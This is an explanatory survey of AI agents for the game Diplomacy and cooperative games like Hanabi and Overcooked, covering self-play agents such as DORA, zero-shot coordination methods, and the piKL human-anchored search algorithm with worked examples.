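# Combining language models, search and self-play for strategic play with people

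## Diplomacy, self-play and the situations training rarely reaches

Research on strategic play with people studies programs that must both compete and cooperate with humans in the same game. Most of the well-known victories of game-playing AI came in games between two sides with opposite interests, such as chess, Go and two-player poker, where a program can become very hard to beat by practising against itself. This self-play prepares it less well for playing with people, because a program that has played only copies of itself may settle on habits that no person shares. Researchers have therefore built programs that combine self-play with knowledge of human behaviour, taken from game records or a language model, and with computation before each move. The best known is Cicero, which Meta built for the negotiation game Diplomacy.

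### The rules of Diplomacy

Allan Calhamer completed Diplomacy in 1954. Seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. The map has 75 provinces, and 34 of them are supply centres. Russia begins with four centres and four units (armies or fleets), and every other power begins with three of each. The remaining twelve centres start unoccupied. A power may keep one unit for each centre it controls, so a captured centre usually means one more unit for the captor and one fewer for the victim. Whoever controls 18 centres wins outright. Renegade Game Studios' *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2023) points out that the draw for powers at the start is the only element of chance.

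Each turn in Diplomacy, every player secretly writes one order for each unit, and all players reveal their orders together. A unit can hold its province, move to a neighbouring one or support another unit, and a fleet can also convoy an army across water. Support is central to the game because all units are equally strong and only one fits in a province. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles et al., 2020) gives an example. France orders its army in Paris to Burgundy. If Germany also sends its army there from Munich, the two bounce, and neither enters. If a second French army in Marseilles supports the move, the army from Paris enters with a strength of two against one. But if Italy attacks Marseilles from Piedmont, the attack cuts the support and the armies bounce again. Germany therefore needs Italy's help to keep the supported French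 army out of Burgundy.

Players rarely make much progress alone, and a unit may support units of any power, so players bargain. In full-press Diplomacy they talk in private before each turn, usually in pairs, and "nothing said is binding" (Calhamer, 1975, *Introduction to Diplomacy*). In the no-press variant players send no messages, but they still communicate through their orders. *No Press Diplomacy* (Paquette, Lu and colleagues, 2019) describes players who propose an alliance by supporting a neighbour's unit, or a draw by ordering a convoy to Switzerland, which no unit can enter.

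Most games end without an outright winner, and the players then need a way to divide the points. Much of the research uses sum-of-squares scoring. If player *i* holds $C_i$ centres at the end, that player's score is

$$\frac{C_i^2}{\sum_j C_j^2}$$

Suppose three powers survive with 16, 10 and 8 centres. The squares are 256, 100 and 64, which sum to 420, so the scores are 61.0%, 23.8% and 15.2%. Scoring in proportion to centres would give the leader only 47%. If one centre moves from the smallest power to the largest, the leader's score rises to 66.0% and the middle power's falls to 22.8%, although it still has 10 centres. Everyone therefore has a reason to watch the leader, even when their own centres are not being taken.

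The scores always add up to 100%, so seven equally good players will average one seventh each, or 14.3%. Experimenters often seat one copy of an agent at a table with six copies of another, and a score above 14.3% means the single agent did better than its opponents on average.

Diplomacy also has a very large number of possible actions. Paquette and colleagues put the average at 26 possible orders per unit. An action is a complete set of orders, one for each unit, so the numbers multiply. A player with five units has about 12 million actions, and a player with 17, the most anyone can hold without having won, has about 10^24. Checking that many at a billion per second would take more than 30 million years. Chess offers fewer than 100 legal moves. The seven players' choices also combine. In the human games that Anthony and colleagues examined, the median movement turn allowed about 10^46 combinations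 of orders. No program can list its options and pick the best, so every Diplomacy agent needs some way to decide which few actions to consider.

### Policies, best responses and equilibria

Calhamer describes a guessing game that comes up often in Diplomacy and is enough to introduce most of the theory. Italy owns Naples and Tunis, and Italy and Turkey each have one fleet within reach of both ports. If the fleets head for the same port, they bounce and Italy keeps both ports. If they head for different ports, Turkey takes one. Treated in isolation, this is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is exactly the other's loss.

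A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. Italy's policy might be to cover Naples 70% of the time and Tunis 30%. A best response is the policy that scores highest against given policies of the other players. Against this Italy, Turkey's best response is to sail for Tunis every time, which wins a centre 70% of the time. If Italy switches to covering Tunis, the same Turkish policy wins nothing. Anthony and colleagues warn that a best response can be arbitrarily poor against policies other than the ones it was chosen to play against.

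An equilibrium (short for Nash equilibrium) is a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only their own policy. Here, Italy and Turkey each choose each port half the time. Turkey then wins a centre half the time whatever it does, and Italy cannot lower that figure.

Self-play is training in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. In the crudest version, each copy learns a best response to the other's latest policy, and in the guessing game this makes the policies cycle. When Italy covers Naples, Turkey learns to attack Tunis. Italy then covers Tunis, and Turkey goes back to attacking Naples. If each side instead responds to the average of the other's past play, a method known as fictitious play, the averages converge on the half-and-half equilibrium. Such results are the theoretical basis for self-play in two-player zero-sum games. In a balanced game of this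 kind, an equilibrium policy does not lose on average, whoever the opponent is.

The guarantee no longer holds in games that involve cooperation. *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses a case in which two allies attack a third power, and one unit must attack while the other supports it. There are two equilibria, since either ally can take either role. Two players who have each learned an equilibrium perfectly well can therefore still fail together. If both have learned to attack, their units bounce off each other, and if both have learned to support, neither unit moves.

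Agents for larger games need two further tools, a value function and search. A value function is a learned estimate of the score a player can expect from a position. For example, it might return 35% for France when France has nine centres and a quiet eastern border. Search means computing ahead from the current position before choosing an action. Suppose one set of orders leads to a position worth 30% or one worth 10%, depending on which of two equally likely moves Germany makes. Its expected score is 20%, so an agent using search would choose it over a safe set of orders worth 18%. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a no-press agent that looks one turn ahead in this way. A neural network proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player, the value function rates the positions that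 follow, and the agent computes an approximate equilibrium among those actions only.

Human knowledge most often enters through an imitation policy, which is trained to predict what people did in recorded games (a method also called behavioural cloning). For France's opening position, it gives the highest probability to the orders that French players wrote most often. Paquette and colleagues gathered 156,468 human games to train such a policy, and their network predicted a player's complete set of orders correctly 23.5% of the time. That is a good result given the number of possible sets, though the prediction was still wrong in about three turns out of four.

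### Rare situations

A rare situation is a position or an opponent's behaviour that an agent seldom or never encountered in its training data or self-play. An agent can end up in one in two main ways.

In the first, the position may be ordinary, but another player acts as no training partner did. The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that what an agent can handle depends on whom it practised with. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) measured this effect in a cooperative control task. It sorted artificial partners into four families by the procedure that generated them, then paired each agent with unfamiliar partners from both its training family and the other three. Agents from two standard training methods depended on the procedure behind their partners. Agents trained with deliberately delayed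 and inconsistent partners did not depend on it in the same way. The experiment is relevant to play with people because a human teammate resembles a partner from an unknown procedure. However, every partner tested was a program, and people may differ from all four families by more than the families differ from one another.

In Diplomacy, an agent could face unfamiliar behaviour such as an ally offering support to the "wrong" unit, or a losing player giving up any chance of recovery to punish a traitor. Calhamer mentions players who threaten to hand their centres to a rival unless they get help. An agent trained only with partners who maximised their own scores would have met little of this.

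The second way is for play to enter a part of the game that neither human records nor self-play cover. Anthony and colleagues counted 21,831 human no-press games with a median length of 20 movement turns, which makes something like 440,000 turns in all. The first turn alone allows about 10^22 combinations of orders. This comparison exaggerates the problem, because many combinations lead to the same position (support for a move that nobody makes changes nothing) and most of the others are silly. Even so, two games between sensible players will usually diverge after a few turns, and from then on an agent relies on new positions resembling old ones.

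Self-play can produce far more games than people have recorded, but they cluster around what the agent already tends to do. The proof that the training method in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 paper reaches an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games assumes that training visits every position infinitely often. Giving every legal action a small chance of being played would ensure this, but in practice their agent explored only actions to which its own network already assigned high probability. They show a position in which France looks strong, but exactly two of Austria's possible actions would dislodge a French unit in Tyrolia. Random sampling has about a one-in-a-million chance of finding either action. If training never tries them, the value function doesn't learn that France is in danger. The team partly addressed this problem by taking good actions and altering the orders of a few neighbouring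 units, which turned up useful new actions much more often than random sampling did.

A neural network outputs probabilities and an expected score even for positions it never reached in training. These outputs have the same format as those for any other position, but no game has tested them.

### What an equilibrium leaves open

An equilibrium may not handle these cases well, even though it is a complete policy with an action for every situation. The definition requires only that no player can gain by changing their policy alone, and changing the plan for a situation that never occurs gains nothing. Kroer, Farina and Sandholm (2017), in *Smoothing Method for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium*, illustrate this with games of two moves. In a simple version, the first player can stop the game at once, with nothing won or lost, or continue. If the game continues, the second player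 chooses between taking 5 points from the first player and taking none. It is an equilibrium for the first player to stop and the second to take none. The first player gains nothing by continuing, and the second gains nothing by switching to the 5 points because the choice never comes up. But if the first player continues by mistake, the second, following the equilibrium, turns down 5 points.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player who follows an equilibrium strategy but responds poorly to an opponent's error still gets what the game was worth at the outset, and misses only the extra gain from the error. This doesn't hold with more players. *Observable Perfect Equilibrium* (2022) notes that different equilibria can then give a player different values, and that following one of them guarantees nothing about performance.

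Reinhard Selten proposed a partial cure in 1975. His method requires every player to choose every action with at least some tiny probability, as if their hands sometimes trembled, then finds the equilibrium as that probability shrinks towards zero. Because play sometimes reaches every branch of the game while the probability is above zero, a bad plan for an unlikely branch lowers the player's expected payoff. Kroer and colleagues computed approximate equilibria of this type and obtained much stronger play in the rarely visited parts of their test games. A stricter variant, which *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) also discusses, makes larger mistakes less likely than smaller ones.

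The cure has two weaknesses in play with people. It requires the agent to put some probability on every action, which the agent cannot do when a player can have 10^24 actions and it considers only a few dozen. It also treats a departure from equilibrium as a one-time mistake, after which everyone plays well again, whereas a person who follows a different convention will do the same thing next turn. To respond well, an agent needs some idea of what that person is likely to do, and it cannot get this from an equilibrium among copies of itself.

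Four approaches address this difficulty. One relies on self-play alone. Another keeps search close to an imitation policy, so that the agent plans around what people do. A third prompts a general language model to choose the moves. The fourth has a language model write code, either for a strategy or for a simulator of the game on which search can run. Hybrids combine these approaches, but it is disputed whether they do better in rare situations and whether staying close to human play makes an agent cooperative and honest.

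## The case for self-play without human data

The case for training without human records is strongest in two-player zero-sum games. If such a game is finite, suitable forms of self-play converge on an equilibrium. A player who follows an equilibrium policy won't lose on average, provided the sides are balanced or the players take turns on each. It doesn't matter which equilibrium the training finds, because all of them give a player the same expected score, even when the opponent's policy comes from a different one. An agent therefore doesn't need to know how its opponent learned to play.

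Self-play in these games also keeps generating new situations, because each copy of the agent earns more by exploiting the other's weaknesses, as Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*. Records of human play contain only what people have tried. They are also expensive to collect, and for many games nobody has collected any.

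DORA, the agent in Bakhtin and colleagues' 2021 paper, is the best test of this approach in Diplomacy. The team trained it without human games or hand-designed rewards for intermediate achievements.

### How DORA learns

DORA (Double Oracle Reinforcement learning for Action exploration) has two neural networks. One is a value function. The other is a proposal network, which gives the probability of each action in a position and so supplies the few actions that the agent considers. On each turn of self-play, the program goes through these steps:

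1. It samples 250 actions for each player from the proposal network and keeps the 50 most likely.
2. It treats the turn as a complete game. Each combination of candidate actions leads to a new position, and the value function's estimate for that position serves as the final score. The program then computes an approximate equilibrium, σ, by regret matching. This procedure repeatedly shifts probability towards actions that would have scored better than the current mixture, then averages the mixtures.
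3. It looks for actions that the proposal network missed. By changing the orders of neighbouring units in good candidate actions, it makes about 1,000 variants, and it finds the one that scores best against σ. If the gain is large enough, that variant joins the candidates and the program computes σ again.
4. It plays an action drawn from σ or, about one time in ten after the opening turns, a random candidate.
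5. It updates the value function towards the average value of the positions that σ leads to.
6. It trains the proposal network to reproduce σ, so a newly found action that earned a place in the equilibrium is more likely to come up as a candidate next time.

Without the third step, the method is called deep Nash value iteration. The value update in the fifth step is

$$V(s) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)V(s) + \alpha\Big(r(s) + \gamma \sum_{a'} \sigma(a')\,V(f(s,a'))\Big)$$

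Here *s* is the current position, *a′* is a combination of all players' actions, σ(*a′*) is its probability and *f*(*s*, *a′*) is the position it leads to. The reward is *r*, γ is a discount on later rewards, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the value function gives France 40%, but the positions that σ leads to are worth 50% on average. With no immediate reward, no discount and a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate rises to 41%. Over many games, these updates carry information about final scores back to earlier and earlier positions.

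The team first tested DORA on France vs. Austria, a variant with the full map but only two players. Five leading players, ranked between 1st and 29th in the variant, played 26 official games after practicing against the agent as much as they wanted. DORA won all 13 games as Austria. It scored 73% as France, which usually wins only about a third of games between agents of similar strength. Correcting for luck in DORA's own random choices lowers its overall score from 87% to 78%, which is still clearly superhuman. Searching for new actions during training added 96 Elo points, enough to score about 63% against the version without it.

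### What the convergence proof requires

Bakhtin and colleagues prove that an idealised version of deep Nash value iteration converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. This version stores a separate value for every position and considers every legal action. Convergence requires the learning rate to shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that the sum of the rates over all updates is infinite. Training must also visit every position infinitely often, because a position's value estimate can improve only when play returns to it.

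The position with the endangered French unit in Tyrolia shows how demanding that is. Austria has more than four million legal actions there. If the agent chose uniformly among them one time in ten during training, it would try any particular action about once in 42 million visits, and the position may never come up twice. The proof describes what happens in the limit, and no feasible amount of training comes close to it.

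The team also measured DORA's exploitability, meaning how much a policy loses to its strongest possible opponent. They trained a second program against a fixed copy of DORA in the two-player variant, and it won 90.5% of games. When DORA also searched for new actions during play, the second program's win rate fell to 85.8%. No opponent could have averaged more than 50% across the two sides against an equilibrium policy. The test was harsher than any a person could arrange, because the second program could consult DORA's probabilities before each turn and train against an opponent that never changed. Even so, the result shows that an agent can beat the best human players while remaining far from equilibrium, and attacks on self-play Go programs suggest the same.

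### Two equally good conventions

With seven players, the method has no such guarantee, even in its idealised version. Bakhtin and colleagues compared a seven-player DORA with DipNet, the imitation policy of Paquette and colleagues, and SearchBot, which adds search to an imitation policy. They also built HumanDNVI-NPU, which trains through similar self-play but starts from networks trained on human games and keeps using the human imitation policy to propose actions during training. The table shows one agent's score against six copies of another, where an even share would be 14.3%.

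| Single agent | Six DipNets | Six SearchBots | Six DORAs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SearchBot | 49.4% | – | 1.1% |
| HumanDNVI-NPU | 45.6% | 36.3% | 3.2% |
| DORA | 22.8% | 11.0% | 3.2% to 7.5% (separate runs) |

DORA scored above an even share among DipNets but below one among SearchBots. Lack of skill may explain part of this, since further training with the search for new actions raised an earlier version's score against SearchBots from 3.5% to 8.0%. It can't easily explain the bottom right-hand entry, where two DORAs trained by the same method from different random starts did very badly among copies of each other, although each plays well with its own copies. The training history of HumanDNVI-NPU points to the same problem, since more self-play made it a worse match for human-like opponents. Its score against SearchBots fell from 36.3% after 50,000 training updates to 28.4% after 300,000.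 These opponents were all programs. DORA's seven-player results against people are covered later, with the agent Diplodocus.

A small game shows how self-play can produce this result. Two allies can each send an army to Munich or Berlin, and they take a city only if both attack the same one. Each ally scores 1 if they take a city.

| | Ally attacks Munich | Ally attacks Berlin |
|---|:---:|:---:|
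| **Agent attacks Munich** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent attacks Berlin** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose an agent currently chooses Munich with probability *p*. When it plays a copy of itself, attacking Munich scores *p* on average and attacking Berlin scores 1 − *p*. If *p* starts at 0.51, Munich is slightly better, so training raises *p*, which makes Munich better still, until the agent chooses it every time. If *p* starts at 0.49, the same process leads to Berlin. The random starting point determines the convention, and the agent scores a perfect 1 with itself either way.

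Two agents from separate runs will choose the same city only half the time, so their average score is 0.5. If a game contains ten independent choices like this and the allies must match on all of them, their chance of success is 1 in 1,024. Suppose people attack Munich 90% of the time. An agent that settled on Munich scores 0.9 with them, and one that settled on Berlin scores 0.1. More self-play won't help the second agent, because it already has a perfect score in training, but a handful of human games would be enough to show that people usually attack Munich.

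### Removing arbitrary conventions

Several research groups accept this diagnosis but not the conclusion that agents need human data. They work on zero-shot coordination, which means cooperating with a new partner without practising together first. The usual test is cross-play, in which researchers pair agents from separate training runs. Nearly all of this work uses games where the players share a single score, so it leaves out the rivalry between allies in Diplomacy.

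One idea is to prevent an agent from using distinctions that a stranger could not agree on. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, do this by training an agent with a copy of itself that sees the game under randomly swapped labels. The swaps are symmetries, which change names but leave the game otherwise the same. If Φ is the set of symmetries and *J* the expected score, other-play looks for the policy that maximises

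$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\; J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2))$$

In the two-city game, other-play would swap Munich and Berlin for the partner in half the training games, so every policy would score 0.5. Suppose the allies could also attack Kiel together for 0.9 each. Kiel isn't interchangeable with any other city, so an agent trained with other-play would choose it and score 0.9 with any other agent trained the same way. It would still score 0 with a person who always goes to Munich.

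Hu and colleagues tested other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game where players see everyone's cards except their own and can give only limited hints. The symmetries in Hanabi are swaps of the card colours. Out of a maximum of 25 points, a standard self-play agent scored 24.0 with itself but 2.5 in cross-play. Other-play raised the cross-play score to 15.3, and adding a training task of predicting which cards were playable raised it to 22.1. Twenty members of a board game club then played one game with each type of agent, averaging 15.75 points with the best other-play agent and 9.15 with a self-play agent. The trial was small, but the other-play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and tied on two.

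Other-play requires someone to specify the symmetries, and it can't remove conventions that don't depend on them. One of the trained agents still used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tackle this by controlling what an agent infers from its partner's actions. Suppose a partner hints that a card is green. Under a convention the hint might also mean that the card is playable. An off-belief agent interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed policy π₀, usually random play, so the hint tells it only that the card is green. It still plans on the assumption that everyone will play sensibly from now on. Its estimate of the score is

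$$\sum_{x} P(x \mid h, \pi_0)\; V_{\pi_1}(x)$$

where *h* is what the player has seen so far and *x* is a full history, hidden cards included, that fits it. *P* is the probability of that history if everyone had been following π₀. The final term is the expected score if everyone follows the new policy π₁ from that point.

Hu and colleagues prove that this procedure has a single solution for a given π₀ and a fixed amount of randomness in choosing actions. Beliefs no longer depend on habits formed in training, so the rules and π₀ determine the best last move, which determines the best move before it, and so on back to the start. Separate runs should therefore arrive at the same policy. The proof covers cooperative games of limited length where players move in turn, which excludes Diplomacy. In Hanabi, an agent that used no conventions scored 20.92 when playing with itself. Repeating the procedure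 with the new policy as π₀ adds conventions in a controlled way. For example, the next agent can infer that a partner who passed up an apparently good move had a reason.

People have responded quite differently to learned and rule-based agents. In an early trial, described in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021) paired participants with an other-play agent and with a program following hand-written rules. There was no statistical difference in the scores, but participants generally viewed the learned agent negatively. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, they found it unpredictable and untrustworthy even when the team scored well.

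*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) followed this with a trial in which 241 people each played four games with each of two agents. Off-belief agents received some of the highest teamwork ratings. The other-play agent scored highest of the tested agents when paired with a range of other programs, but people again rated it about the same as the hand-written program. The team's score with a person was only weakly related to that person's rating of the agent (a correlation of 0.20, excluding an agent that played at random). Agents got lower ratings if they more often discarded a card that was certain to be playable given the information they had, which suggests that people notice visible mistakes as well as results.

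### Training with more variety

The other main approach is to expose an agent to many conventions so that it learns to adapt. Much of the evidence comes from a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a small kitchen and earn points by delivering soup. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) showed that agents trained without human data played very well in this game with copies of themselves but far worse with a program imitating a person.

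Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, responded with fictitious co-play. They first trained 32 agents by separate self-play and saved each one at the start, middle and end of its training. This gave them partners with different conventions and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent as a best response to the whole pool. The agents in the pool no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

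In a trial with 114 people, teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soup than teams with any of the alternatives, and participants preferred it too. One alternative was trained with a partner that imitated people, but Strouse and colleagues had recorded just 25 human games and used half of them to build that partner. The trial therefore doesn't show that fictitious co-play would beat training with a partner built from a large human dataset. Fictitious co-play also relied on having unskilled partners in the training pool. With only fully trained agents in the pool, deliveries alongside a separate model that imitated people fell from 10.6 to 4.7.

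The pool of training partners can still omit things that people do. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where tomato soup takes more work than onion soup. Agents that maximise the score all learn to make onion soup, so the final agent never practises with a cook who prefers tomatoes. When a person starts a tomato soup, the agent spoils it. A larger pool of score-maximising partners would still not include a cook who prefers tomatoes.

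*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tries to cover a wider range of conventions by searching for ones that work badly with one another. In its Overcooked trial, people scored higher with the resulting agent than with an expert human partner. The participants also followed several different conventions, and the one that ordinary self-play found suited only half of the situations where the conventions differed.

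Jha and colleagues vary the kitchen instead of the partner, training an agent only with itself in kitchens drawn from about 10^17 possible layouts. In a fixed kitchen, an agent can succeed by memorising a sequence such as "go to the third square and pick up the item". When the layout keeps changing, it has to learn how the task works. The same should apply to the two-city game, because "always attack Berlin" is useless on a map without Berlin. But an equally arbitrary rule, such as "attack the more northerly city", would still work. The team recognised that separate runs might share a habit such as always walking clockwise, so they also paired their agents with agents trained by other methods. Their agents still did well.

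They then ran a trial with 80 people in two kitchens that the agent had not trained in. It outscored fictitious co-play but scored below E3T, both of which had trained in those kitchens. E3T is another self-play method, which adds random actions to the partner's play and learns to predict what the partner will do. Participants still rated the new agent higher than E3T, and it bumped into them less often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it gave way to people even when their plans were inefficient, which would lower the score but make it a more pleasant partner.

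These gains have not carried over well to harder games. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) collects results for Overcooked V2, a version designed to require more coordination. In its six test kitchens, standard self-play agents score between 145 and 195 when paired with themselves. In cross-play, neither other-play nor fictitious co-play averages above 62 in any kitchen. Some of these kitchens require partners to establish a convention during the game. Programs written by language models do much better, and a later section discusses them.

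Cross-play scores in Hanabi are now close to perfect, but they are a poor guide to play under human conventions. Chirra and colleagues report that one set of off-belief agents scores 24.3 in cross-play. The same agents score 5.6 with a bot that follows conventions popular among human players, while that bot scores 21.1 with itself. (The scoring is severe, since a team that loses all its lives gets zero.) An older set scores 19.7 with bots trained on records of human games, but only 5.2 with the convention-following bot. Hanabi's rules don't specify which conventions a group of players has agreed on, so an agent can't learn them by training on the rules alone. It has to learn them from the players, either during the game or beforehand.

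## Search held close to human play: the piKL algorithm

An imitation policy trained on records of human games can learn people's conventions and predict their moves fairly well, but it tends to play worse than the people it imitates. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, give the example of Maia, a family of neural networks that predict the moves of chess players at a given rating. Maia1900 learned from about 10 million Lichess games between players rated 1900 to 1999, but it plays below that level in all but the fastest games, where people have little time to calculate. In Go, imitation programs trained on masters' games have not got past mid-expert level online.

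Self-play has the opposite problem, as its agents often choose different moves from people. Jacob and colleagues tested three versions of KataGo, a leading Go program that learned by playing itself. These versions chose the same move as professionals only 35% to 43% of the time, while an imitation policy matched the professionals' moves 57.8% of the time. In no-press Diplomacy, DORA correctly predicted 29.1% of the orders that people gave their units.

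Jacob and colleagues argue that an agent can be both strong and human-like if it searches for better actions than the imitation policy would choose but is penalized for departing from that policy. The imitation policy is the anchor policy, written τ.

### The penalty for leaving human play

The penalty depends on the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence), which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the agent's policy π and the anchor policy τ, it is

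$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a) \log \frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and large when π favours actions that are unlikely under τ. Suppose France can defend, attack or try an unusual convoy, and people choose these 70%, 29% and 1% of the time. A policy of always defending has a divergence of log(1/0.70), or 0.36, while a policy of always ordering the convoy has a divergence of log(1/0.01), or 4.6. If people never ordered the convoy, giving it any positive probability would make the divergence infinite.

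The agent then maximises

$$\mathcal{U}(\pi) = u(\pi) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \tau)$$

where *u* is its expected score against the other players' policies, and λ is the anchor strength. Say France expects a score of 0.10 from defending, 0.12 from attacking and 0.20 from the convoy, and the opponents' policies are fixed. Copying people earns 0.107 on average and costs nothing. At λ = 0.1, always ordering the convoy earns 0.20 but incurs a penalty of 0.46, which is a bad bargain. At λ = 0.01, the penalty is only 0.046, so the convoy beats copying people.

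The best policy is a mixture. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one action to another can't raise the total, so the quantity Q(*a*) − λ log(π(*a*)/τ(*a*)) must be the same for every action, where Q(*a*) is the expected score of action *a*. Solving for π gives

$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{Q(a)}{\lambda}\right)$$

The sign ∝ means that the results still have to be scaled to add up to 1. For France, the formula gives these policies:

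| Action | Anchor policy τ | Expected score Q | Policy at λ = 0.1 | Policy at λ = 0.01 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Defend | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.003 |
| Attack | 0.29 | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.010 |
| Convoy | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.987 |

At λ = 0.1 the policy still looks human, but its expected score is 0.109, barely above the anchor policy's 0.107. At λ = 0.01 the expected score rises to 0.199, but the policy retains almost nothing of the way people play. The agent will play an unlikely action only if its advantage is large enough. This threshold matters a good deal in rare situations, and a later section calculates it.

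### From Hedge to piKL-Hedge

In a real game the opponents' policies aren't fixed, because every player is trying to anticipate the others. Jacob and colleagues start from Hedge, an older algorithm for finding equilibria. It simulates many rounds of the same decision and keeps a running total, called the regret, for each action. In every round each simulated player draws an action from its current policy. The regret of each action *a* then changes by

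$$u(a, a_{-i}) - \sum_{a'} \pi(a')\, u(a', a_{-i})$$

where *a*₋ᵢ stands for the actions that the other players drew. The first term is what *a* would have scored against them, and the sum is what the current policy would have scored on average. In the next round, each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its regret. An action whose regret is higher by 1 is therefore about 2.7 times as likely.

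If both players in a two-player zero-sum game use Hedge, their average policies converge to an equilibrium. The result is weaker with more players or shared interests, where joint play converges to a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which no player would gain by committing in advance to a single action while the others carried on as before. *Regularized Conventions* (2023) points out that Hedge also doesn't guarantee that the equilibrium will be close to any particular policy. For example, two simulated allies could settle on attacking Berlin even though people nearly always choose Munich.

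Jacob and colleagues' version, piKL-Hedge, builds the penalty into each round. For each player, it works as follows:

1. Set the round number *t* and the cumulative value CV(*a*) of every action to zero.
2. Add one to *t* and compute the policy

$$\pi^t(a) \propto \exp\!\left(\frac{\eta\, \mathrm{CV}^{t-1}(a) + t\lambda\eta \log \tau(a)}{1 + t\lambda\eta}\right)$$

3. Draw an action from this policy, and observe the actions that the other simulated players drew from theirs.
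4. Add to each CV(*a*) the score that action *a* would have earned against those actions.
5. Return to step 2. After the last round, output the average of the policies from all the rounds.

The learning rate η controls how fast the policy reacts. With λ = 0, the anchor policy drops out of the formula and the algorithm reduces to Hedge. With a positive λ, the cumulative values and the anchor term both grow in proportion to *t*, so neither eventually dominates. If the average score of each action settles at Q(*a*), the exponent approaches Q(*a*)/λ + log τ(*a*), the formula used for the table above. In the French example with λ = 0.1 and η = 1, the probability of the convoy is about 10% in the tenth round and falls to 2.7% by the 512th, close to its limit of 2.5%.

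The Diplomacy agent built on this algorithm, piKL-HedgeBot, runs 512 such rounds before each turn. It looks one turn ahead, using a value function trained on human games and candidate actions from an imitation policy. The imitation policy is also the anchor for all seven simulated players, so the search models opponents as playing roughly as people do and keeps the agent's own play human-like.

### What the theorems guarantee

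An agent can always copy its anchor policy and pay no penalty, so it has no reason to accept a penalty larger than the score it could gain. This is the intuition behind a bound that Jacob and colleagues prove for games with any number of players. If π̄ is the average policy after *T* rounds, then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar{\pi} \,\|\, \tau) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\frac{R^T}{T} + D\right)$$

Here *D* is the range of possible scores, and *R*ᵀ is the total regret, measured on scores after the penalty. With a suitable learning rate, the total regret grows only as fast as the logarithm of *T*, so *R*ᵀ/*T* approaches zero and the bound approaches *D*/λ, which halves when the anchor strength λ doubles.

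The bound is loose, however. When scores run from 0 to 1, it is 10 at λ = 0.1. In the French example, no policy can have a divergence from the anchor above 4.6, so the bound excludes no policy. The policy that piKL reaches has a divergence of about 0.012. Experiments are needed to determine whether the agent stays close to human play at a useful value of λ.

In two-player zero-sum games, piKL-Hedge also ends up near an equilibrium of the original game, without the penalties. Neither player can gain more than λβ by changing policy, where β is log(1/τ(*a*)) for the action that the anchor policy makes least likely. If λβ differs between the players, the larger value applies. If the least likely action has a probability of 1%, β is 4.6, so the possible gain is at most 0.46 at λ = 0.1 and 0.0046 at λ = 0.001. If the anchor policy gives an action zero probability, β is infinite and the guarantee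 no longer limits the gain.

Jacob and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with Colonel Blotto, in which two players each divide coins among several fields and try to win the most fields. Raising λ brought the policy closer to its anchor and made it more exploitable. The near-equilibrium result doesn't cover seven-player Diplomacy, where the theory guarantees only low regret and a bounded distance from the anchor.

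The Blotto test used an anchor policy that made all actions equally likely, so τ drops out of the formula, leaving π(*a*) ∝ exp(Q(*a*)/λ). The result is a quantal response equilibrium, a model of imperfect players that McKelvey and Palfrey introduced in 1995. Players in this model make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, and each expects the others to behave the same way. With a uniform anchor and λ = 0.1, France would order the convoy 55% of the time, compared with 3% when the anchor comes from human games. The human anchor policy adds information about which good actions people tend to overlook, which a quantal response equilibrium lacks.

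### Tree search with a human anchor

Ordinary tree search already contains a penalty of this kind. In chess and Go, where players move in turn and see the whole board, programs commonly use Monte Carlo tree search. It explores possible continuations in a series of simulations. At each position along the way, a simulation follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q(a) + c\,\tau(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n(a)}$$

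where *n*(*a*) is how often the search has already tried move *a*, *N* is the total for all moves in that position, and *c* is a constant. When the simulation reaches a new position, a value function estimates the result, and the program updates the average score Q of every move on the path. At the end, the share of simulations that went to each move becomes the program's policy. The second term gives a bonus to moves that τ makes likely, and each further try reduces it.

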